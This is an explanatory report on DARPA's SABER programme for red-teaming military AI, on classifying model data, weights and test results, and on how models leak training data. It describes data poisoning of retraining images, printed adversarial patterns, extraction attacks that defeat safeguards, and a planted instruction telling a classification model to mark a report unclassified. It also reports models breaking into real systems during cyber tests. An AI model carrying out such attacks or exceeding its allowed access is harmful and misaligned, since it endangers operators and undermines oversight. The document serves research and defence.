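In another example from the announcement, a team breaks into the store of images that developers use for retraining and alters them so that the next model performs poorly in one particular environment but still performs well on test ranges. Officials could then fly that model over a range for months without finding the fault. DARPA intends to test poisoned data pipelines, but it does not guarantee that a system's owners will retrain on any particular team's poisoned images.

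The first exercise uses an autonomous ground vehicle driving cross-country to a goal. The red team tries to reduce its average speed by confusing the software that interprets its surroundings. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a would-be bidder assumed that the vehicle would come from RACER, an earlier programme, and the agency's reply neither confirmed nor corrected this. DARPA describes RACER's product as algorithms, datasets and neural networks that can drive any suitably equipped vehicle off-road without satellite positioning or pre-mapped routes.

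The second exercise uses rotary-wing drones, and the red team tries to make them fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The two machines present quite different problems:

| | Ground vehicle | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the red team | Lower the average speed | Lower the share of missions that succeed |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, satellite positioning, laser ranging, radar | Cameras, perhaps thermal imaging |
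| Light | Daylight and the vehicle's own lights | Ambient light only |
| Movement | Predictable paths, so an attacker can lay a trap beside the track | Approach from any direction |

The vehicle's extra sensors should make it harder to fool, because a printed picture of a boulder has no depth for the laser to measure, but the red team knows roughly where it will drive. Bastian's planners chose two such different machines hoping that attacks that work on both will also work on untested systems.

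SABER is due to last 24 months, with four for preparation, nine for each of the two exercises, and two for writing up. Each exercise contains four week-long experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. The government team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, to establish a baseline, and starts using the companies' new attacks in the second. DARPA told bidders to budget for four trips to Seattle and four to West Point in New York.

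In a one-week exercise, a drone team that wanted to compare four access levels, in morning and midday light, with and without an attack, would have 16 conditions to test. At 150 passes for each, it would need 2,400 passes, or more than 340 a day. The organisers will have to make fewer comparisons or accept less certain results, and they have not published how many runs they plan. They also intend to make the terrain harder as the ground experiments go on, so they will need runs without an attack on the same terrain at each stage to separate the effects of the attack from those of the terrain.

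DARPA expected to start in early November 2025, but the contracts came later. Bastian's programme awarded contracts dated 1 February 2026 to BAE Systems ($3.9 million) and Lockheed Martin ($4.7 million). John Keller reported in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) that more awards might follow. In May 2026, Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year contract for $4 million. Kitware leads the work on physical attacks and has brought in Scientific Systems Company for its experience with autonomous machines. The three contracts total about $12.6 million, excluding any government spending on its own team and on the vehicles.

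If the 24 months began with the February contracts, the first exercise started in June 2026 and will end in February 2027. No results from it were public by early December 2026.

### What the ARTE score rewards

DARPA scores the red team with a formula it calls ARTE, for AI Red Team Effectiveness. It is the same score as the *R* in Bastian's briefing:

ARTE = 1 / (*θ*P·*P* + *θ*T·*T* + *θ*C·*C*)

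As before, *P* is the share of performance that survives the attack, *T* and *C* are the attack's time and cost, each scaled between zero and one, and the *θ*s are weights that add up to one. According to the announcement, the red team aims to lower the drones' success rate, which confirms that *P* should fall as the attacks improve.

Suppose each of the three weights is 1/3. In the baseline experiment, the attack leaves the ground vehicle with 90 per cent of its speed, so *P* is 0.90. Let *T* be 0.80 and *C* be 0.70. The average of *P*, *T* and *C* is 0.80, so ARTE is 1/0.80, or 1.25.

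DARPA wants the score to rise by 10 per cent in the second experiment, 20 per cent in the third and 40 per cent in the fourth, all measured from the baseline. A 40 per cent rise would bring the score to 1.75, which requires the average to fall to about 0.57. If time and cost stay the same, *P* must fall to about 0.21. A vehicle that drives at 10 kilometres an hour without an attack, and at 9 in the baseline experiment, would have to slow to about 2. But the team could reach the same score without slowing the vehicle any further if it delivered the same weak attack in roughly half the time and for half the money (cutting *T* to about 0.43 and *C* to 0.38).

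The formula gives odd results at the extremes. With equal weights, an attack that stops the vehicle completely but uses the maximum time and money scores 1.5, while one that slows it by 5 per cent and uses almost no time or money scores nearly 3.2. In general, a nearly harmless attack that is free and instant scores higher than a slow, expensive and devastating one unless *θ*P is more than one half. DARPA has not published its weights, and it says they may differ between the two exercises.

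There is a case for rewarding cheap attacks, because the brigade has a printer and a small budget, and a trick that any unit can copy within days may worry a commander more than a perfect attack that takes a laboratory six months. DARPA also says it designed the metric to produce a range of trade-offs instead of one best attack. That seems fair, as long as people look at *P*, *T* and *C* separately. A single score of 1.75 could describe a disabled vehicle or one that is barely affected, and it does not help an engineer repair the detector.

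The score is also hard to compare across exercises. The organisers will decide how to scale time and cost only after each baseline experiment, so a score of 1.75 against the ground vehicle may not mean the same as 1.75 against the drones. Because 1/*R* falls as attacks become more damaging, quicker and cheaper, it works better as a rough measure of safety than as a proxy for operational security risk, which is how Bastian's slides describe it. Even as a measure of safety, it covers only the attacks that this team thought of.

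### Who may take part, and what they may publish

SABER is a Secret-level programme. Some of the research between exercises can be unclassified, but DARPA requires everyone who attends the experiments to hold at least a Secret clearance. Non-American organisations cannot take part. Permanent residents of the United States may work on the unclassified parts, and a university that employs foreign researchers needs a plan to keep them away from the rest.

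Companies had to deal with these rules before they could bid. The programme's security classification guide, the document that lists which facts are classified, is controlled unclassified information. A company had to request it by 31 March 2025, 19 days after the announcement, and attach a cybersecurity self-assessment. The lead company on each bid also had to be able to store Secret material before the award and show that it could get a Secret computer system accredited within 90 days after it. BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin have done classified work for decades, but a start-up with a good method for fooling cameras would probably have needed to join a larger firm's bid.

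DARPA also rules out any technique classified above Secret. An enemy technique such as the printed sheets could easily be known only from a Top Secret report, and someone would then have to sanitise the report before SABER's red team could copy the technique. The rule lets more people take part in the exercise, but the simulated enemy may lack the real one's newest ideas.

DARPA also controls what the red team knows about its target. Under the announcement, DARPA will not supply passwords, ready-made backdoors or model weights before an attack, so the team has to gain its own access. Yet in its answers to bidders, DARPA says it will experiment with white-box, grey-box, black-box and hidden-box access. The organisers may release more information in some experiments, or they may count a team as white-box once it steals the weights. In either case, the experiments could show how much protection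 secret weights give a real vehicle, compared with 26 points in the invented drone test.

Companies and government share everything they create within SABER's red team. The team has no two-way communication with the system's owners, and it learns about the target from its own attacks and whatever the organisers release. The owners will receive feedback, but DARPA has not said how detailed it will be, and making the system more robust is outside SABER's scope. The owners are research groups already working for the government, so sharing the findings with them should be easier than with an ordinary commercial developer.

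Anyone who wants to publish must first get DARPA's approval, because the agency considers the research likely to disclose the performance of military systems. The rule makes sense, since a table showing which patterns defeat which vehicle at what distance would help an enemy. But the same table would settle much of the argument over whether laboratory attacks work outdoors. Kitware's press release describes the company's approach in a few general sentences, and outsiders may never learn much more, so the lack of published results is not evidence that the vehicle has performed well or badly.

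The red team's cyber tools create another risk, because a tool that breaks into one network can break into others. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, and later raised the count to four. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfigured range had left them connected, and neither the company nor its testing partner had noticed. A tool that escaped from a classified range could also carry secrets out, so the range needs to be physically disconnected from outside networks, and someone independent needs to check this before every test.

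### British patches and trials

British work on physical attacks began earlier and on a smaller scale. DASA has funded the company Advai since 2020, at first to develop ways of confusing AI that people would not notice. Advai later developed the printable patterns in a project with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), and a second phase was nearly complete by April 2025. David Sully, Advai's chief executive, says the patterns can make a detector mislabel a vehicle or miss it entirely.

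Sully also says that the company can design the patterns on a black-box basis, which would be more useful to a red team. But he does not say at what distances and angles, or in what weather, the patterns work, and a van they hide at 20 metres may be visible at 200.

Advai is British, so it could not have bid for SABER. The exclusion protects American secrets, but it also keeps out a company with several years' experience of this problem. The British and American governments could still exchange methods directly, and they cooperate on testing military AI in other ways.

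In May 2025 the British government announced a five-day trial at Portland Harbour in a press release, *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air*. About 200 Dstl scientists took part, along with sailors, air crews, companies, and participants from the United States and Australia. They recorded visible-light, infrared and radar data from ships, ground vehicles, and crewed and uncrewed aircraft during mock missions. The trial was the third in a series called WINTERMUTE, held to supply data for developing and checking systems that detect and recognise targets.

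The press release mentions no attacks on the AI, so the trial counts as data collection and ordinary testing. A red team could still use the recordings by adding an adversarial pattern to real infrared footage from a moving ship, with spray, glare and vibration. This would make a much better simulation than one built from clean pictures. The simulation would also be sensitive, because the footage shows what British sensors can see.

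In *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), an opinion piece for the British AI security research partnership LASR, Stuart Nelson writes that developers must test defence AI under real-world conditions as well as in laboratories. His main reason is that human supervisors cannot always react quickly enough, or notice what a system has failed to show them. For example, if a system misses a truck in a video and leaves it off the map, the operator has no particular reason to check the original video.

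Testing that claim requires a field exercise rather than a simulation of the model alone. SABER's organisers plan to count a human supervisor's decisions as part of the result. If the operators catch most of the detector's mistakes, the danger is smaller than the laboratory figures suggest. But if they trust a map on which the detector has marked nothing, a printed sheet could do as much harm in the field as in the laboratory.

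## How classification applies to data, models and test results

After a week on the range, a red team has thousands of images, a table of detection rates, several printed patterns and perhaps a copy of the model's weights. Before any of this goes to the developer, someone has to work out which parts are classified. The American classification rules are detailed and mostly public. But officials wrote them with documents and equipment in mind, and the rules are easier to apply to a list of failures than to a set of weights.

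### How an item becomes classified

Under the Obama administration's 2009 order, information becomes classified when an official with written authority decides to classify it. The government must own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government. The information must also fall under one of eight grounds, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The most relevant ground for testing covers the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" that bear on national security.

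Under the ownership condition, officials ordinarily cannot classify the weights of a detector that a company trained with its own money on its own pictures, however useful those weights might be to an enemy. But if a red team tests the detector for the government, officials can classify the results. The company may then be barred from reading about the weaknesses found in its own model.

The order bars officials from classifying information to conceal inefficiency, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. A programme office therefore cannot lawfully classify a failed test result just because it is embarrassing. This rule is hard to enforce because a failed test nearly always reveals a vulnerability, which can be a valid reason to classify the result. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify something, the order requires officials to leave it unclassified.

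Officials record their decisions in a security classification guide. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) contains the current rules for these guides. It took effect on 17 January 2025 and replaced the corresponding parts of *DoDM 5200.01-V1* (2012), the first volume of the department's general information security manual. A guide lists each sensitive fact with its level, the reason for classifying it, and a date or event for declassification. Officials may not use ranges such as "Unclassified to Secret", so they must write a separate entry for each level.

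In the invented case of the drone and the printed sheets, the guide might have three entries. The fact that the detector sometimes misses covered vehicles could be unclassified, how often it misses them could be Secret, and the fact that an enemy unit already prints such covers could be Top Secret. Each classified entry must also explain how people can discuss the subject in unclassified terms, or state that they can't. A well-written guide would give the red team a sentence it could safely use with an uncleared engineer.

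Everyone else applies these decisions through derivative classification. Anyone who copies, summarises or restates classified information must carry its marking over to the new document. If a tester writes in an email that the drone reported only 36 per cent of the trucks under the printed sheet, the email becomes Secret. A 40-page report containing that figure becomes Secret too, although the order requires writers to put classified material in a separate addendum whenever practicable if it makes up only a small part of the document.

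Red teams also find things that no classification guide covers. A contractor who finds something that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. In its SABER announcement, DARPA told bidders to mark such material in their proposals as awaiting a determination and to protect it at the classification level the bidders recommended. The first two experiments in each SABER exercise are about two months apart, so a 30-day wait could take up half the time between them.

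Officials have to review each classification guide at least every five years, or sooner if the system changes significantly, but a developer may retrain a detector every month. Officials can issue interim guidance in a memo, which must go into the guide within a year. They can also tie declassification to an event, usually with a limit of 25 years. For a list of a detector's failures, a sensible event might be the withdrawal of the last drone carrying the old weights, provided the new model doesn't fail in the same ways.

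### One target-recognition system, item by item

The Department of Defense manual lists information that officials should consider classifying, including a system's accuracy, resolution and failure rate, the countermeasures against it, and the plans, raw output and results of tests. An official can classify a listed item only after identifying the damage its disclosure would cause.

The table illustrates how the rules apply to the invented drone. A real programme's guide could differ on every row.

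| Item | Rule that could make it sensitive | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The manual's rule on commercial hardware, by analogy | The design may be public, but knowing that this drone uses it would help an enemy build a closer surrogate |
| Training images | The order's ground for weapons systems and operations; resolution, on the manual's list | The pictures show how much detail the camera captures, and perhaps where the drone has flown |
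| Labels | Compilation; protection of intelligence methods | "Truck" reveals little, but a full list of labels shows which vehicles analysts can tell apart |
| Weights | Derivative classification, if training counts as restating the data | Someone might recover facts about the training images from them |
| Accuracy by target type | Accuracy, on the manual's list | An enemy could choose the vehicles that the drone recognises least often |
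| List of failures | The order's ground for vulnerabilities | It shows when and how to hide |
| Attack pattern | Countermeasures, on the manual's list; protection of intelligence sources | Anyone could print it, and a copy of the brigade's own sheet would show that someone had reported on it |
| Repair | Counter-countermeasures, on the manual's list | The images added for retraining show what the old model missed |

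The manual allows officials to classify the fact that a particular weapon uses an unmodified commercial product, but not the product itself, even if it is critical to the weapon. The rule concerns hardware, but the same reasoning applies to a detector architecture that anyone can download. Officials could leave the architecture unclassified and still protect the contract line that names it.

The repair can be secret even though it removes a weakness, because not every drone receives the new weights on the same day. An enemy who learns what the developer has fixed also learns what still works against drones that haven't been updated. Some of these items could be CUI without being classified. The 2018 exemption for Project Maven, for example, kept training data and performance metrics from being released under public records requests without classifying them.

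Compilation can make a set of harmless items sensitive. Suppose the red team makes 2,400 passes over trucks, and the result of any one pass is unclassified. When the team puts the results into a spreadsheet with the hour, height and type of vehicle, anyone reading it can see that the drone misses two trucks in three when the sun is low and hardly any at noon. No single pass reveals this. Officials may classify the spreadsheet if the pattern meets the order's ordinary tests, but they should not do so merely because it holds a lot of information. Combining classified items can also raise the level of classification.

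Noguchi points out in 2023 slides on digital engineering models (detailed computer descriptions of a system's parts and connections) that classification guides rarely specify the context in which a fact is classified, so people apply the classification in every context. If read literally, a guide that makes "detection rate" Secret without stating the conditions could also make a detector's score on public photographs of family cars Secret.

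### The status of weights trained on classified data

Nobody can trace a training image to a particular weight in a model, so it is hard to say whether the weights contain classified information. The Obama administration's order defines information as any knowledge that people can communicate, whatever its physical form. It defines derivative classification to include "generating in new form" information that is already classified, which training on Secret images arguably does. *Securing Sensitive AI*, a blog post by the contractor Everforth ECS, simply asserts that models trained on sensitive data inherit its classification.

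In *The Collection Fallacy*, which is about the law on intelligence collection, Feldman (2026) argues that models learn patterns and do not store records. The argument applies here too. A small detector might have 3 million two-byte weights, or 6 megabytes in all. An uncompressed colour image 640 pixels square takes up about 1.2 megabytes, so the weights have room for roughly five such images. A detector trained on 100,000 of them can therefore have stored at most a tiny fraction.

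But a model can reveal a secret without storing a picture. If the detector reliably distinguishes real tanks from a certain type of decoy, anyone with a copy can find that out by testing the detector on photographs of both. The storage argument is also much weaker for large language models. A model with 100 billion weights of the same size takes up 200 gigabytes, which could in principle hold 40 million two-page reports. Researchers have also recovered training text from such models.

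Official guidance settles parts of the question:

- ISOO's notice of March 2026 confirms that the existing order and regulations apply to AI systems. It restricts what staff may enter into them but gives no rule for the weights that training produces.
- In joint guidance with other American agencies and those of Britain, Australia and New Zealand, NSA (2025) advises that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. If a detector trained on Secret images examines a public photograph, the answer depends on whether "input" includes the training images.
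- In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees American intelligence agencies, issued interim guidance on AI and intelligence collection. As Feldman describes it, an agency that merely acquires a commercial model has not collected its training data. If the agency fine-tunes the model on data that the collection rules cover, it must follow all the usual rules on keeping and searching that data.

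The third document treats fine-tuned weights as carrying over obligations from the training data, but it was written to regulate intelligence gathering, not to set classification levels. Classification guides for individual programmes may well specify how to classify such weights, but outsiders would not know because the Pentagon does not authorise the public release of even unclassified guides.

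The manual's rule on hardware offers a reasonable middle course for model weights. Officials may classify equipment if it reveals classified information or if someone could exploit it to do so. Under this test, a model trained on Secret images would be Secret if a capable attacker could extract Secret information from it. Officials would need a red team to attack the model before they could decide its classification, and everyone on that team would need clearance for the original images. A failed attack would be weak evidence that the model is not Secret, since a better one might succeed later.

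Classifying the whole model at the level of its most sensitive input is simpler and more cautious. Suppose 99,900 of the detector's 100,000 training images are unclassified, 99 are Secret and one is Top Secret. The weights then become Top Secret, and engineers with only Secret clearances can no longer retrain the model. Every drone that carries the model also becomes Top Secret, which is a problem because the enemy may shoot one down. The programme would probably leave out the Top Secret image and accept a slightly worse detector.

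Developers can sometimes keep part of a model unclassified by separating training on unclassified data from further training on secret data. If *w*₀ is the set of weights from the first stage and Δ is the change produced by the second, the finished model uses *w*₀ + Δ. The company can keep *w*₀ in its ordinary offices while the government guards Δ. But if the red team finds a fault that lies in Δ, the company's engineers may not be able to reproduce it.

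Until recently, the Pentagon could often avoid the question of whether a language model trained on classified data is itself classified. The Decoder reported that the Pentagon let models read classified data but not train on it. Reading a document does not change a model's weights, although the prompts and answers still need protection. Under the plan reported in March 2026, the question would arise for every model that companies trained on classified data. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy efforts at Google and OpenAI, also warned that staff could obtain information they are not cleared to see if the whole department shares one model, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military*.

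A model's classification level could also rise after people start using it. A blog post from Canisius University argues that if a Secret-level language model produced an answer containing Top Secret information, the model itself would become Top Secret and have to go offline at once. This could happen even if nobody had trained it on Top Secret material, because a model can combine lower-level facts into a more sensitive conclusion. On this view, if a red team found a flaw by provoking such an answer, some of the people who could fix it would lose access to the model.

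### Export controls on unclassified information

An engineer may break the law by sharing a file that has no classification marking. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations restrict technical data about military equipment on an official list, including information needed to operate, test, repair or modify that equipment. A red team's account of how a military drone's detector fails, with advice on how to fix it, could easily qualify.

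Under these rules, showing technical data to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, unless that person is a permanent resident. An engineer on a work visa could need government authorisation to look at unclassified failed frames on a colleague's screen in California. The restriction could hinder AI companies, many of which employ researchers from abroad. A company can set up a separate team of citizens and permanent residents, but the person who understands the fault may not be eligible to join it.

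The Commerce Department runs a second set of controls for products with both civilian and military uses. These controls are more likely to apply to a general-purpose model that a company also sells to ordinary customers. Both sets of rules largely exempt public information, so a published paper on adversarial patterns could normally circulate freely. The same patterns might be restricted if shared with measurements of their effect on a particular military camera.

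Export controls can also cover weights that contain no secret data. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The rule was motivated by concern about what someone could do with a model, whereas classification by inheritance depends on the information that went into it. A future government could restrict the same weights on both grounds.

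### British and NATO rules

The British and NATO systems have the same general purpose as the American one but divide up the decisions differently.

| | United States | United Kingdom | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Confidential, Secret, Top Secret | OFFICIAL, SECRET, TOP SECRET | NATO RESTRICTED, NATO CONFIDENTIAL, NATO SECRET, COSMIC TOP SECRET |
| Who sets the level | Officials with written authority, whose decisions others apply | Normally the person or organisation that creates the information | The member country or NATO body that creates the information |
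| How markings limit foreign access | NOFORN bars all foreign nationals; REL TO names the countries that may receive it | UK EYES ONLY bars other countries; further markings can name permitted ones | Members share on a need-to-know basis; release outside NATO needs the originator's consent |

The lowest classification for British government information is OFFICIAL, so a department's test report is always classified at some level. For more sensitive contracts, the Ministry of Defence sends the company a security aspects letter, which lists the classified parts of the job and their levels. The letter serves much the same purpose for the company as an American classification guide. A letter that covers "the model" without listing weights, training images and test results separately would create the same confusion as a vague guide.

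Which countries may see a document depends on its release markings, not its classification level. A Secret American report marked as releasable to Britain can go to a British officer with the right clearance and a need for it, while a CUI report marked NOFORN cannot. Allied classification levels also don't match exactly. Britain abolished its CONFIDENTIAL tier in 2014, so NATO CONFIDENTIAL has no direct British equivalent and the two sides have to agree how to handle it.

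Information from a foreign government is also subject to that government's rules. Under the Obama administration's order, American officials presume that disclosing such information without authorisation would damage national security if it was supplied in confidence. They must protect it at least as strictly as the foreign government requires. Under the Department of Defense manual, the country or organisation that produced the information keeps the authority to classify it. An American red team that used infrared footage from the British trial at Portland Harbour would therefore probably need the British government's agreement before showing the failed frames to an American developer.

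Sharing restrictions are harder to apply when allies train a model together. Suppose five NATO members each contribute pictures to a shared detector, and one of them refuses to let a company in a sixth country see anything derived from its pictures. An official could remove those pictures from a shared folder, but the developer would normally have to train the model again without them. The red team would then have to repeat its tests, because the retrained model might fail differently.

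Export law can still apply after classification officials have approved a transfer. Since September 2024 an exemption has let approved organisations in Britain and Australia exchange many controlled defence items and data with American ones without a separate licence for each transfer. The exemption excludes a list of technologies and does not replace security clearances. Exporters in Britain also need to check British controls, which cover electronic transfers of military software and technology.

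### Over-classification and the October 2026 pilot

Over-classification can delay or prevent repairs. If officials mark a whole set of test results Secret because of one figure, the developer's uncleared engineers can't see the other results, and a team testing a similar system elsewhere may never learn they exist. The red team may then find the same fault twice. The order encourages people who hold classified information to challenge markings they believe are wrong, and forbids retaliation against them. But an uncleared developer does not hold the information, so it has to rely on someone in the government or at a cleared contractor to challenge the marking.

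None of the public material measures how often over-classification happens in AI testing. The general problem is old and well documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* notes that Congress passed a Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, and the Department of Defense manual warns producers of intelligence against applying so much security that their product is no use to its readers. For example, a threat report is no use to a red team if nobody on the team is allowed to read it.

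In a memo of 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of an AI system for managing classification, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). He blamed "dysfunction" in the existing procedures for incorrect classifications that burden security systems, make it harder for systems to work together, and slow innovation by trapping data in separate parts of the department. He also said the procedures delay the release of information and erode public trust.

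The Air Force developed the system, called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). Under the memo, the department must begin a small pilot within six months. If it succeeds, ACME will become the single authoritative reference for every original classification decision in the department. In an August notice to industry, officials said that hundreds of people have the authority to make these decisions and work with outdated software. They also reported high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

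A single up-to-date reference could help a red team considerably. A tester could look up whether a detection rate is Secret for one type of vehicle or for all of them, and quickly find out if two programmes classify the same fact differently. The Department of Defense manual already requires officials to check for such conflicts and has them start preparing machine-readable guides. But ACME could not answer a question that no official has decided, and the classification of model weights may be one such question.

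Josh Wallin, a defence researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce both over-classification and under-classification, but warned that it could also produce mistakes faster. A 1 per cent error rate across the paper backlog, for example, would affect 1.4 million pages. Under-classification is harder to correct, because an official can later release a report that was wrongly marked Secret but can't retrieve a list of failures that an enemy has already copied.

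Wallin also pointed out that an enemy could piece together a secret from many separately released facts. A system that examines one document at a time could miss this risk, just as someone reading the result of a single pass would not see that the drone struggles when the sun is low. ACME would need a record of what the department has already released, and that record would be a valuable target. ACME would also need its own adversarial testing, because if it uses a language model, someone could hide an instruction in a test report telling the model to mark the report unclassified. The Pentagon did not immediately answer DefenseScoop's question about which AI models the pilot would use.

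## How AI models leak the data they were trained on or given

To judge whether a trained model is classified, officials need to know what information someone could extract from it. Secrets can leak from an AI system in at least six ways.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | A way to query the model | Passages or pictures from the training data |
| Membership inference | A record to check, and the model's outputs | Whether that record was in the training data |
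| Reconstruction | The weights, or numbers the model computed from an input | An approximate copy of the input |
| Theft of weights | A way into a server, or a crashed drone | The whole model, with unlimited time to study it |
| Run-time disclosure | An account, or a way to plant a document | Documents that the system looks up for its users |
| Retained prompts | Access to the vendor's logs | Whatever users typed, and the answers |

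A measure that closes one route often leaves the others open. Deleting a vendor's logs, for example, does not remove data from the model's weights. Congress has begun to treat leakage as a security threat. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) describes a section of the defence bill that the House passed that December. The section requires a department-wide AI security policy that covers data leakage, tampering, prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

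### Memorised text and pictures

A language model learns by predicting the next word of its training text. If a passage appears many times in that text, storing it almost word for word is an effective way to reduce prediction errors. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues checked 1,800 outputs from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that they suspected were memorised. They found text copied from the training data in 604 of them, including people's names and telephone numbers.

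Companies have since added safeguards against such copying. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, using only the access that any paying customer has. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel in long, nearly verbatim passages, compared with 76.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent for Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent for GPT-4.1. The researchers had to defeat safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1 first, but not in the other two.

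These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. The figures also overstate the typical risk, because the researchers mostly chose books that another model had memorised heavily. Even so, most of their experiments recovered 10 per cent of the book or less. But they did extract a nearly complete novel from a product whose developer had tried to prevent this.

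Later training can also undo safeguards by accident. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models, which means training them further on a smaller set of texts, and then tested their recall of 81 books. For 30 of the books, models fine-tuned on work by the same author reproduced between 2.5 and 10.8 times as much of the text as OpenAI's GPT-4o did with its normal safeguards. Even the higher multiple could be a small share of a book if GPT-4o reproduced very little. For the other 51 books, models fine-tuned only on the works of Haruki Murakami also reproduced more of the text, although the books were by other writers. Murakami's novels don't contain those writers' sentences, so the models must have stored them before fine-tuning, and the safeguards had kept them from appearing.

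Suppose a ministry trains a model on secret reports and teaches it not to recite them. A unit that later fine-tunes the model on harmless maintenance manuals might cause it to recite the reports after all. The red team would need to repeat its leakage tests after every round of fine-tuning.

Novels are an imperfect stand-in for intelligence reports because a famous novel exists online in many copies. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that language models generate a passage that appears ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appears once. A report that appears once should therefore be much safer. But officials forward, quote and summarise reports. In the invented case of the brigade, the sergeant's remark that the third sheet works until about ten could end up in 40 documents.

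Copyright researchers also count only near-exact copying. An enemy would learn just as much from a paraphrase saying that the sheets stop working in mid-morning, but that paraphrase would score zero on the published measure.

Image generators can reproduce pictures from their training data, unlike detectors, which output only labels and boxes. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues recovered about 100 near-copies of training pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion by prompting it with the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated ones. A generator trained on secret drone footage could leak frames in the same way.

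### Membership inference and the likelihood ratio

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. Suppose the enemy army suspects that someone is passing its orders to a foreign intelligence agency. The agency has trained a language model on the stolen orders, and the enemy has captured a laptop with a copy of the model. The enemy already has all of its own orders and wants to know which of them the agency has, because the people who handled those orders are suspects.

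Models usually make smaller errors on records they trained on. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) traces the history of attacks that exploit this. In 2018 Yeom and colleagues flagged every record with a low error, or loss, as training data. This caused many false alarms because some records, such as a routine fuel order, are easy for any model to predict, even one that never trained on them.

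The likelihood-ratio attack, which Carlini and colleagues developed in 2022, corrects for this. The attacker trains many reference models on similar data, some with the record and some without it, and notes the loss *ℓ* that each one has on the record. The attacker then measures the real model's loss and calculates

Λ = *p*(*ℓ* | record in training set) / *p*(*ℓ* | record not in training set)

Suppose the reference models trained on a certain order have an average loss of 0.4 on it, the others have an average of 1.0, and both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the captured model's loss is 0.5, Λ is about 20, meaning that loss is 20 times as likely if the order was in the training set as if it was not. For the fuel order, both groups might average 0.5. Λ would then be 1, and the attacker would learn nothing about whether the model was trained on that order.

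Even a ratio of 20 isn't proof that an order was stolen. If the agency has stolen 100 of the enemy's 10,000 orders, a ratio of 20 raises the chance that a given order is among them from 1 per cent to about 17 per cent. The enemy has to decide how high a ratio to require before it acts. The table compares two attacks on these 10,000 orders.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (share of stolen orders flagged) | 60% | 10% |
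| False-positive rate (share of other orders flagged) | 20% | 0.1% |
| Average accuracy over the two groups | 70% | 55% |
| Stolen orders flagged | 60 | 10 |
| Other orders flagged | 1,980 | about 10 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 3% | about 50% |

Attack A is more accurate on average, but it leaves the enemy's investigators with 2,040 orders, nearly all of them irrelevant. Attack B does little better than a coin toss on average, but it gives them about 20 orders, half of which were stolen, so it is much more dangerous to whoever passed on the stolen ones. This is why researchers now report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, often 0.1 per cent. A ministry that tested its model and reported only "55 per cent accuracy" could badly mislead itself.

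The attack takes a lot of computing power to run on language models because it needs so many reference models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 of them on public web text, each with between 10 million and 1 billion weights. They scored attacks mainly by AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random training record above a random record that wasn't in the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

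Under conditions typical for large language models, where the models saw each record once in a training set matched to their size, the attack's AUC stayed between 0.547 and 0.699. With a smaller set of about 1 million examples, the AUC for one model reached 0.753 after a single pass. For a model of the same size, ten passes over a full-sized set raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. At very low false-positive rates, however, the attack sometimes identified fewer training records after later passes than after earlier ones, so the extra passes may not help an enemy who needs to be sure that a record was in the training data.

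Hayes and colleagues then took the 1,000 records that the attack flagged most strongly. Of these, 713 had been in the training set, compared with about 500 expected by chance. They could not extract any of the 713 with reasonable effort, and the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. An attacker can therefore sometimes tell that a document was in the training set even when extracting it is impractical, and a red team that tests only for recitation will miss this kind of leak.

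Military detectors may be more exposed than these language models, because engineers usually train a detector on the same pictures many times. In the original 2022 tests, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the attack identified 8.4 per cent of the training pictures of an image classifier with ten categories and 27.6 per cent for one with 100. It identified 1.4 per cent of a language model's training data.

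A state could easily afford to train a hundred small detectors as references, but it would need pictures similar to those from the secret camera. It would also need the exact frame it wanted to check, which it would rarely have. It could more realistically check for the text of its own orders, which it would already have.

### Reconstruction and stolen weights

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker searches for an input that would have produced a model's numerical outputs. In 2015 Fredrikson and colleagues reconstructed faces from a face recogniser using only a person's name and the model's confidence scores. The faces were blurred, but skilled volunteers could pick the right person from a line-up in up to 95 per cent of attempts.

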